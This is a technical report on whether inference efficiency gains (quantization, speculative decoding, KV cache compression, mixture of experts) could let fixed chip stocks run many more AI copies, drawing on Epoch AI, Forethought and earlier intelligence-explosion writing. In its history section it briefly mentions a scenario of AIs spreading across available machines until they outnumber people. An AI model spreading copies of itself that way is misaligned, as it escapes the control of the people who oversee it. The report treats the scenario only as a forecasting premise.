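# Could a software-only efficiency breakthrough free enough compute to multiply AI copies?

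## What would it mean for software to free compute for more AI copies?

The companies that build the leading large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run them on huge stocks of specialised chips. Adding to those stocks is slow and expensive because it takes new chips, buildings and electricity. Software can change much faster. If an engineer, or perhaps an AI model, finds a way to run the same model with half the computation, chips that ran one copy of it can run two. Models now do a good deal of skilled work, including part of the research that goes into better models, so a large saving of this kind would act like a sudden increase in the workforce, with no new hardware.

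### Models, chips and copies

A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute the next one, appends it and repeats the process. A page of prose takes several hundred of these rounds, and in each round the chips perform multiplications and additions using a large part of the parameters.

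Training creates the model by adjusting its parameters over weeks or months, using enormous quantities of text and practice tasks, until its output is good. Inference runs the finished model to do work. Training uses compute once, while inference uses more with every token. Compute for both is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ, analysts often convert a mix of them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

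Once a model is trained, its parameters are a file that takes almost no resources to copy. Human skill can't be copied this way, so a hospital that needs a second surgeon cannot duplicate the one it has. *Train once, deploy many*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, bases an economic argument on this difference: developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but running one instance takes only a few dozen.

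A model file does no work until it runs on chips with enough memory to hold the parameters and enough speed to do the arithmetic. So in what follows, a "copy" means one running instance of a trained model, working on its own stream of text. Operators usually load the parameters once onto a group of chips and use that group to serve many streams together, so each copy uses a share of the group. Each stream also needs its own memory for the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it from the start.

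### The arithmetic of copies

Three quantities fix the number of copies a company can run:

copies = (compute given to inference × share of it used productively) ÷ compute per copy

AI companies decide how much of their compute to use for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. OpenAI divided them between serving users and doing research and training. The productive share of compute is always below 100%, because chips sit idle when demand dips and busy chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory. Compute per copy is the number of FLOP needed per token times the number of tokens a copy processes per second.

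The equation is true by definition, so it can't establish on its own that more efficient software will multiply copies, but it does show what else must stay constant for copies to increase in proportion to efficiency. In an invented example, a company gives 100,000 chips to inference, uses 40% of their capacity productively, and needs 0.02 of a chip's capacity for each copy, so it can run two million copies. If a software change halves the compute per copy and nothing else changes, the count rises to four million. If the new method also leaves the chips waiting on memory more often, and the productive share falls from 40% to 30%, the count is three million. If the company then moves half of its inference chips to training, it can run 1.5 million copies, fewer than before the software change.

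A k-fold cut in compute per copy therefore gives k times the copies only if the other two terms stay the same. Forecasts often assume that they do. One example is a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the model, a fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher. When efficiency doubles, it runs two, and after another doubling, four. This simplification is reasonable for studying a feedback loop, but it assumes that a company would use all its spare chips to run more copies.

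Each additional percentage point cut from the compute per copy adds more copies than the one before. A 50% cut doubles the number of copies the same compute can run, a 75% cut quadruples it, and a 90% cut multiplies it by ten. Going from a 90% cut to a 95% cut is a difference of only five percentage points, but it doubles the number again, to twenty times the original.

### How large, and how sudden

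There is no agreed measure of what counts as a substantial gain, so this report uses its own cut-offs, which don't come from any published source. A gain below 2× counts as routine engineering, one between 2× and 10× as large, and one above 10× as a breakthrough.

A breakthrough in this sense has to be quick as well as large, because steady work can also add up to a large gain. If the compute needed to run a model of given quality halved every six months, a tenfold gain would arrive in about twenty months without anyone having had a remarkable idea. Companies could see that gain coming and plan for it, but they would have less chance to do so if it arrived in a single month. The breakthrough also has to come from one change, or a small group of related changes, that improves efficiency well beyond the trend.

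### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train, faster, smarter

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes progress in software as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, which covers both inference efficiency and training efficiency. Inference efficiency is the amount of useful work, at a fixed quality, that a unit of compute yields when it runs a model. Training efficiency is the capability that a unit of compute yields when it creates one. Only inference efficiency enters the equation for copies directly. If a new method cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten and changed nothing else, the finished model would have the same number of parameters and need the same compute per token, so the company could run no more copies on its inference chips.

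A developer can also free compute indirectly, by spending extra training compute to make a smaller model as good as a larger one, because the smaller model takes less compute to run. *Train once, deploy many* puts this into a formula. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on inference. Epoch AI assumes that doubling I doubles the output, since twice as many copies do twice the work, and that cutting T by a factor x can be offset by raising I by a factor x^c. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, ten times the training compute would let a company get the same output from a tenth of the inference compute. A breakthrough in training could therefore reduce the compute needed for inference, but only after the company had trained a new model, and only within limits, since the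 trade-off typically holds over just a few factors of ten.

The company may also prefer not to make the trade. Forethought's report contrasts two OpenAI successors to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo did roughly the same things at lower cost, whereas GPT-4 could do more. According to the report, developers are generally much more excited by advances like GPT-4.

The same chips can also be used to run each copy faster or make it more capable, instead of running more copies. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that extra computing power might improve the quality of a program's thinking, though less straightforwardly than it increases the number of copies or their speed. On a fixed stock of chips, a copy that writes twice as fast takes about twice the compute each second, so half as many can run and total output stays the same. A very large efficiency gain would probably be split among copies,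 speed and capability. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) might yield a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. If the factors multiply, copies and speed together account for a factor of 4,000, leaving a factor of 250 for capability.

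Software changes can also reduce the number of copies a developer can run. Since 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models work through a problem at length before replying, which uses more compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a new model needs a hundred times more inference for each task, its developer can at first run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reaches the same conclusion. Forethought's report on automated research considers an AI that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

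This is why inference efficiency is defined in terms of useful work at a fixed quality. A method that halves the compute per token frees no compute if the model then needs twice as many tokens for the same work.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that software could suddenly fill existing hardware with AI predates language models. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a then popular argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060 because processing power to match the human brain would soon be cheap and the software would follow within two decades. They asked what would happen if the software came late. Sandberg (2010) explains the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk. If AI is limited by hardware, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford,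 leaving little for further copies. If it is limited by missing ideas, chips keep improving in the meantime, so when the ideas come there is a "hardware overhang", enough capacity to run many copies, or fast ones, straight away. Salamon (2011) likewise listed copying and high speed among the reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined AIs spreading across the available machines until they outnumbered people.

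All of these writers imagined spare chips being available to run a new program. The chips of 2026 are already in use, so an efficiency breakthrough would have to free capacity on them. A closer precedent is the "algorithm overhang" mentioned in *Superintelligence*, a stock of ready-made algorithmic improvements that a new AI could adopt. Bostrom thought this possible but perhaps less likely than the other kinds of overhang, though the book also allows that software improvements might offer gains of several orders of magnitude. A comment in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, objected that developers would probably have used any easy improvements on the way to human-level AI, an objection that has held up well. Another comment noted that overhangs of hardware and of unread text can each happen only once. The same is true of an efficiency gain, since a company can't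 make the same tenfold saving twice.

Training a language model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands by Forethought's 2025 estimate. A software efficiency gain would multiply that already large number. Sandberg's hardware-limited case from 2010 assumed instead that anyone with barely enough computing power to build a human-level AI would have barely enough to run it.

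Forethought's 2025 report calls a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from software alone, with chips held fixed, a "software intelligence explosion". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated what might happen once AI can do all the work of AI research. It gave a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, would fit into one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The piece warns against trusting the exact figures, which cover AI progress in general, and copies that need less compute are only part of that progress. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave a median estimate of seven million, with very wide margins. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, but that comparison relies on chips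 still to be installed, which a software-only estimate must exclude.

If the number of chips stays fixed, the case for a sudden multiplication of copies depends on three questions. The first is whether today's models waste enough computation for a further tenfold cut to be possible at the same quality. The second is who would find that cut. Human engineers have been looking for years with a strong financial motive, so AI models would have to find something those engineers missed or find it much sooner. The third is whether the company that owns the chips would use the freed compute to run more copies, when it could just as well train a bigger model or let its existing copies think for longer.

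## How many copies can existing chips run?

The figure of seven million digital workers is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. OpenAI publishes no such count, so Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's chips produced in a day and, with less certainty, how many tokens amount to a day of human work.

### From chips to tokens

Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the time and allocated about 44% of them, or 480,000, to inference. An H100 can theoretically do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 480,000 of them running constantly at peak speed could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that only 5% to 30% of that capacity did useful arithmetic, which reduces the total to around 10^25 FLOP a day.

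OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI guessed that the model uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and 10^25 FLOP is enough for between 17 and 100 trillion tokens.

Usage figures offer a second way to estimate the same quantity. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and at that growth rate would have sent about 4 billion a day by September. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, and software developers who pay for direct access to the models add another quarter, OpenAI was generating about 20 trillion tokens a day by then. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

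As a check, Epoch AI noted that Google's models were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Google's totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write, and models usually read several times more than they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes the same point about including text that models read, but for a later Google figure.

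Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. Leading models in 2026 generate roughly 35 to 60 tokens a second for each user. If GPT-5 ran at similar speeds, OpenAI was generating about four to six million streams of text at once, averaged over the day. If each stream counts as one copy, this is the number of copies that a breakthrough would multiply.

### From tokens to workers

How much human work those streams could do is a harder question, and Epoch AI answered it in two ways.

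People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may not be true.

The other conversion is based on how long people take to do a set of tasks, as timed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Most of the tasks are software jobs, such as debugging a program. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of work would take it 800,000 to 8 million. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output equals a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

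Epoch AI combined the two because the rate varies widely with the job. For instance, GPT-5 can translate a document in far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to, but it needs many more on METR's tasks. The combined median is seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about the number of copies is much larger than the effect of even a tenfold breakthrough. Such a breakthrough would still multiply the true number by ten, and this ratio is more useful than the absolute count for judging the effect of a software change. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI companies together employed roughly 10,000 people when Epoch AI made the estimate.

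### Why counting by brains gives a smaller number

An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, often put at 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, seven million, is only 70 times larger. The error may come from an earlier version of the calculation, since Epoch AI puts the number of workers at "tens of millions" in the essay's abstract, and 50 million would give a ratio of 500.

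Working hours explain part of the remaining gap. A simulated brain on a chip runs around the clock, while each worker in the token count works eight hours a day. At three shifts a day, 100,000 brains would do the work of roughly 350,000 workers, which narrows the gap to about twentyfold.

The rest is a disagreement about how much computation a day's work takes. At the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, eight hours comes to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 would use between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP for the same eight hours, or six to 360 times less. Both figures could be right, because a brain also sees, moves a body and learns as it goes, little of which helps to debug a program, and the token figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do. The brain figure is also very uncertain. For work that models already do, the token figure is the better guide, since it starts from what a real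 model used. The brain figure is more relevant to a machine that could replace a person entirely, but only if that machine needed as much computation as a brain.

### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters have often estimated instead how many copies of a model its training chips could run once training ends. By the usual approximation, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each training token, and running the model takes two per parameter for each token generated. The chips can therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on, in the same length of time, if they are equally efficient at both. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. Its chips could then generate 45 trillion in the next 100 days, or about five million a second, enough for roughly 600,000 copies at human thinking speed. The model's size cancels out, so on this method a bigger model yields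 more copies only if it also trained on more text or in less time.

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* applied the same idea to an imagined human-level AI arriving around 2036. Karnofsky assumed that it would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Most of those copies would need future hardware. OpenAI's inference chips of autumn 2025 would have needed about 270 years to perform 10^30 FLOP, and they could have run only about 1.2 million copies of Karnofsky's AI at once.

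Dean (2025) estimated the number of copies from particular chips and model sizes in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. In the summary, Dean projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of the company's compute. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed if people think at ten words a second, as Dean assumes. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million human thinkers from the summary but only about 19 million from the table.

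Both of Dean's figures already assume a software breakthrough, so neither can serve as a baseline for measuring one. Dean expected the company's best model to shrink from ten trillion parameters to two trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable. That fivefold software saving was in addition to new chips designed for inference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also relies on future hardware in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

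Dean's forecast of the chip supply has held up so far. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million.

### What new chips do to the count

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of AI chips grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. By then, Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are uncertain because the companies seldom disclose which chips they use; DeepMind's could be between 1 and 2.5 million. They also exclude chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to serve OpenAI's models to their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says this exclusion may affect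 the estimates by around 10% to 25%.

OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 used in the seven-million estimate. If OpenAI had kept running GPT-5 the same way, its new chips alone would have raised the count to about 13 million workers by the end of the year.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again during the year. OpenAI would then have about seven million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for about 50 million workers with the same model and the same split. Spending since then fits the forecast. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each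 year, so tripling spending buys almost four times the compute.

Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were probably running, assuming installation takes three months. The five companies together used less than half of those, and OpenAI used between 10% and 15%. The stock is still growing quickly, although Epoch AI finds that growth in quarterly additions has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier.

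Counting chips in H100-equivalents probably understates how many copies newer chips can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the unit by a chip's peak 8-bit performance, but running a model also depends on memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for both and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

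If a company ran ten times as many copies as a year earlier, and its hardware had improved at Li's rate, software would account for a factor of only about 2.2. A tenfold software breakthrough would equal about a year and a half of chip growth at that pace. The company would reach that number of copies sooner, but it would probably have reached it anyway if chip growth had continued.

### How many tokens the world's chips could write

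In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI started from the supply of chips and imagined running a single model, Kimi K2.6, on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That is about 3.4 million chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 was made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and anyone can download its parameters. It has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and scores about as well as GPT-5 did on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

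Epoch AI calculated how long a rack of 72 chips would take to do the arithmetic and to move the data, and assumed that the slower of the two determines the speed. It then adjusted the result to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. This cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack from more than 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

The number of copies existing chips can run depends heavily on context, the amount of text a model must take into account as it writes. The right-hand column below converts a day's output into workers by dividing it by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed per working day on METR's tasks.

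| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

Coding agents typically read about 25,000 tokens per request, and long sessions can run to several hundred thousand, so the lower two rows are the relevant ones for the kind of work that METR times. Between the first row and the last, the context grows sixteenfold and the output falls fortyfold, mainly because a longer context takes more arithmetic and a larger KV cache. If a breakthrough allowed ten times as many copies to run on short requests, moving the work to long requests could erase the whole gain.

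These figures are consistent with the estimate for OpenAI. Nineteen trillion tokens a day from 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. Running Kimi K2.6, each would produce about 750 tokens a second in the middle row of the table and 60 in the bottom row, and GPT-5 probably takes more compute to run.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, reached a far lower total of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, each writing 100 tokens a second through a 40-hour week. That comes to 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, well within METR's range. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens alone would supply 6.6 million workers. The two counts therefore assume fairly similar output per worker but differ in their estimates of how much text the chips can produce. Epoch AI's estimate of chip output deserves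 more weight because Epoch matched its model to measured runs.

### Speed, and work that models cannot do

A number of copies means little without their speed, which Epoch AI's worker count leaves out. In Dean's forecast, a thousand of the inference chips expected for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, filling the chips' memory. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but with 440 times fewer copies, total output would fall by a factor of about 15. Halving the number of copies doubles their speed only in the middle of this range. Near either end, memory or the time chips take to communicate becomes the limit.

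Models also can't do many jobs, however fast they run. Epoch AI's figure of seven million workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and in late 2025 there were many tasks it could not do with any amount of compute. Models have improved greatly since then, but there are still tasks they can't do. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Running ten times as many copies of one of these models would let a company do more of the work the model already does well, but would help much less with a job that includes an essential step no copy can do.

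## Which software changes let the same chips run more copies?

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of them at once. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Decode leaves most of a chip's computing capacity idle unless many copies share the chip, and much of the work on efficiency puts that idle capacity to use.

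The chips sit idle because they do arithmetic much faster than they read from memory. In *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) puts an H100 at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, but only 3.3 terabytes a second read from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), and runs on eight H100s. To write one token, the chips must read all 140 GB of parameters, which takes 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. If the eight chips served a single copy, they would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for memory.

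Operators get around this by batching. They advance many copies by one token in the same step, so that all of them share one fetch of the parameters. Erdil derives the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch:

b* = (p × C) ÷ (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B the bytes it can read per second. For 16-bit numbers on an H100, b* is about 300. Adding a copy takes almost no extra time until the number of copies reaches b*, after which each further copy lengthens the step and total output stops rising. A single long prompt passes this threshold by itself because the chip reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits prefill while memory traffic limits decode.

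Batching is standard practice, so operators already benefit from it. But they often can't fit anywhere near 300 copies in a batch because the KV caches fill the memory first.

### How many copies fit in memory

When a model writes a token, it looks back at the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For every earlier token, each layer of the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and together these make up the KV cache. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. Its cache then takes

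2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

where the first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the two bytes per number. A context of 100,000 tokens, as in a long coding session, needs 33 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the parameters take 140 GB of it. The remaining 500 GB holds the caches of 15 copies.

If a new method compressed the cache eightfold, each copy would need about 4 GB and the same chips would hold about 120 copies. Each copy would still write around 41 tokens a second, because the chips would still read nearly their whole memory once per step, which takes about 24 milliseconds.

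This holds only if the chips can do the arithmetic for 120 copies fast enough. Each token needs 140 billion operations for the parameters, plus more for attention. Erdil's formula for the attention operations is 4 × layers × query heads × head size × context length. With 64 query heads, as in Meta's Llama 3 70B, attention adds about 260 billion. For 120 copies the total is 48 trillion operations, which would take eight chips 6 milliseconds at full speed. Reading from memory takes four times as long, so memory remains the limit. The margin would be much smaller if the compression method required more calculation. Erdil notes that the cache compression in DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, quadruples the arithmetic for attention. The same increase here would bring the total arithmetic time to 18 milliseconds.

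Whether compressing the cache helps depends on context length. At 1,000 tokens per copy, the chips have room for about 1,500 uncompressed caches, and with that many copies the arithmetic already takes slightly longer than the memory traffic. Compression would free memory, but the chips would have no spare arithmetic capacity to run more copies.

### Techniques for a finished model

Some techniques leave the trained model unchanged or nearly unchanged. An operator can install them across its chips as an ordinary software update, so they are the most likely source of a sudden increase in copies.

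Better code can let the same chips run more copies. Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips often wait for results from one another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a program that splits this work into small waves, so that the chips calculate one wave while the data for the next is still travelling. It ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing code, and up to 1.96 times as fast where response time mattered most. The model performs the same calculation as before, so the speedup doesn't reduce quality.

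Operators can also store the model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each parameter takes one of 15 values between −6 and 6, and every 16 parameters share a scale factor that multiplies those values. Including the scale factors, each parameter takes about 4.5 bits, so the model is 3.6 times smaller than at 16 bits. According to Erdil's model of serving costs, generating a million tokens with Llama 3 70B on rented H100s costs $0.70 with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit. The 4-bit version is also about 50% faster for each user. These costs and speeds are calculations for short contexts, where parameters account for most of the memory traffic.

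For large models, the loss of quality can be very small. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Replay the Curvature*, convert finished models to NVFP4 without retraining them. Their method rounds the parameters in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each rounding error. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters kept 99.35% of its accuracy over seven benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 100.84% of its original result, a gain presumably due to chance.

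Small models have less redundancy to absorb rounding errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, at roughly 4 bits, an open model with 32 billion parameters had no loss, while one with 7 billion lost 2.1 points and one with 3.7 billion lost 6.9. These tests used short prompts, so they can't rule out a loss on long ones. The loss also depends on the method. In *QATFactory* (2026), simple rounding cut an 8-billion-parameter model's mean score on mathematical reasoning from 52.1% to 48.1%. Training the model with rounded numbers during the last phase gave a score of 50.8%, but this method requires training and can't simply be applied to a finished model. Developers can also train in 4 bits from the beginning. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to 8-bit training for a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens.

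How much of this gain an operator gets from a fixed stock of chips depends on the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but only if the parameters and the intermediate results are both in 4 bits. Otherwise, the format saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Rounding the intermediate results also accounts for the loss in quality. It lowered the largest K2-Horizon model's score by 0.74 points, while rounding the parameters alone had essentially no effect. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit intermediate results, which on existing chips is no faster than using 8 bits for both.

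Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. When memory is the limit, this pass takes about as long as generating a single token. The large model accepts each guess with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model, respectively, assign to that token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and supplies a token of its own. This rule guarantees the same statistical distribution of text as the large model would produce alone, so quality does not drop.

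If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

The leading 1 stands for the token that the large model itself adds. At a = 0.8 and k = 4, the result is 3.4. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for Llama models, so 0.8 is realistic.

Gains in live service are smaller. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced a simpler system, which guessed one token at a time, with one that guesses up to five. At moderate speeds, the same chips produced 51% more tokens with V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and 52% more with V4-Pro, the larger one. DeepSeek could instead keep total output unchanged and deliver text to each V4-Flash user 60% to 85% faster.

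Two things limit the gain. First, some text is hard to guess. In offline tests with longer drafts, a small Qwen model advanced by 5.6 tokens per pass on mathematics but only 3.5 in open-ended chat. Second, when the chips are busy, each rejected guess uses arithmetic that another copy could have used. DeepSeek had kept to one guess at a time because longer drafts of fixed length reduced total output under heavy load. The new system estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and submits fewer guesses when demand is high.

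*DSpark* also contains a much larger figure. When V4-Flash has to deliver at least 120 tokens a second to every user, the new system produces 661% more tokens than the old one, or 7.6 times as many. But the old system could barely run at that speed, and Cheng and colleagues decline to treat the figure as a representative speed-up. Claims of a sudden efficiency breakthrough need the same check of the baseline, since almost any improvement looks enormous when the old system is close to failing.

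DeepSeek trained the draft model without changing the large model, and deployed it two weeks after releasing the V4 preview. An operator could therefore run 50% more copies at the same speed within weeks of having the idea.

Prompt caching reduces the computation needed for prefill. In each turn, an AI agent issues a command and receives the result, and the next turn's prompt repeats everything that came before. Suppose an agent starts from a 20,000-token prompt and adds 1,000 tokens in each of the next 79 turns. A model that processed the whole prompt every time would process 4.8 million tokens. If the operator keeps the KV cache between turns, the model processes only the new tokens, 99,000 in total, or 48 times fewer. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a later model. Operators that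 already cache prompts can't gain this saving again, and caching doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate output.

### Techniques that need a new model

Apart from prompt caching, these quick techniques have measured gains of less than twofold, and the calculated gain from 4-bit numbers is about threefold. Changes to the model's design have produced larger savings.

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token, so it needs about 1/33 as much arithmetic as a conventional, or dense, model of the same size. The saving is smaller at equal quality, because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be better.

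Sending each token to only a few experts reduces memory traffic much less than arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses. If tokens choose their experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens uses 63% of the experts and a batch of 256 uses 98%, so with a large batch the chips must fetch almost all the parameters. For arithmetic and memory traffic to balance, V4-Pro would need about 33 times as many copies in a batch as a dense model, or roughly 10,000 at 16-bit precision. Only operators with many simultaneous users can fill such a batch, and only if each copy's cache is small.

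DeepSeek has spent several generations shrinking the cache. Its V2 model of 2024 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Erdil puts the cache of V3, which uses the same method, at about 60 KB per token, compared with 360 KB for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with conventional attention. The reconstruction takes extra arithmetic, which can become the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. V3.2 added sparse attention in 2025. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but the chips must still store the whole cache in case a later token attends to other parts of it.

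V4 also reduces storage by merging the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of what a common design with 8 key-value heads and 16-bit numbers would need.

V4.1-Flash caches only 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's figure and 1/437 of that for DeepSeek's first model. Most of its 40 layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, so the whole model keeps only four. Three of these hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes in 4-bit form, plus 68 bytes for the indexer, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes. The model also keeps a small separate cache for the last 128 tokens.

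If the 70-billion-parameter model in the example had a cache this small, a 100,000-token context would take 89 MB, and the spare 500 GB would hold 5,600 copies. But even if attention took no compute, eight H100s could process at most 57,000 tokens a second with this model, enough for only about 1,400 copies at the original speed. A cache 370 times smaller would therefore allow at most about 90 times as many copies.

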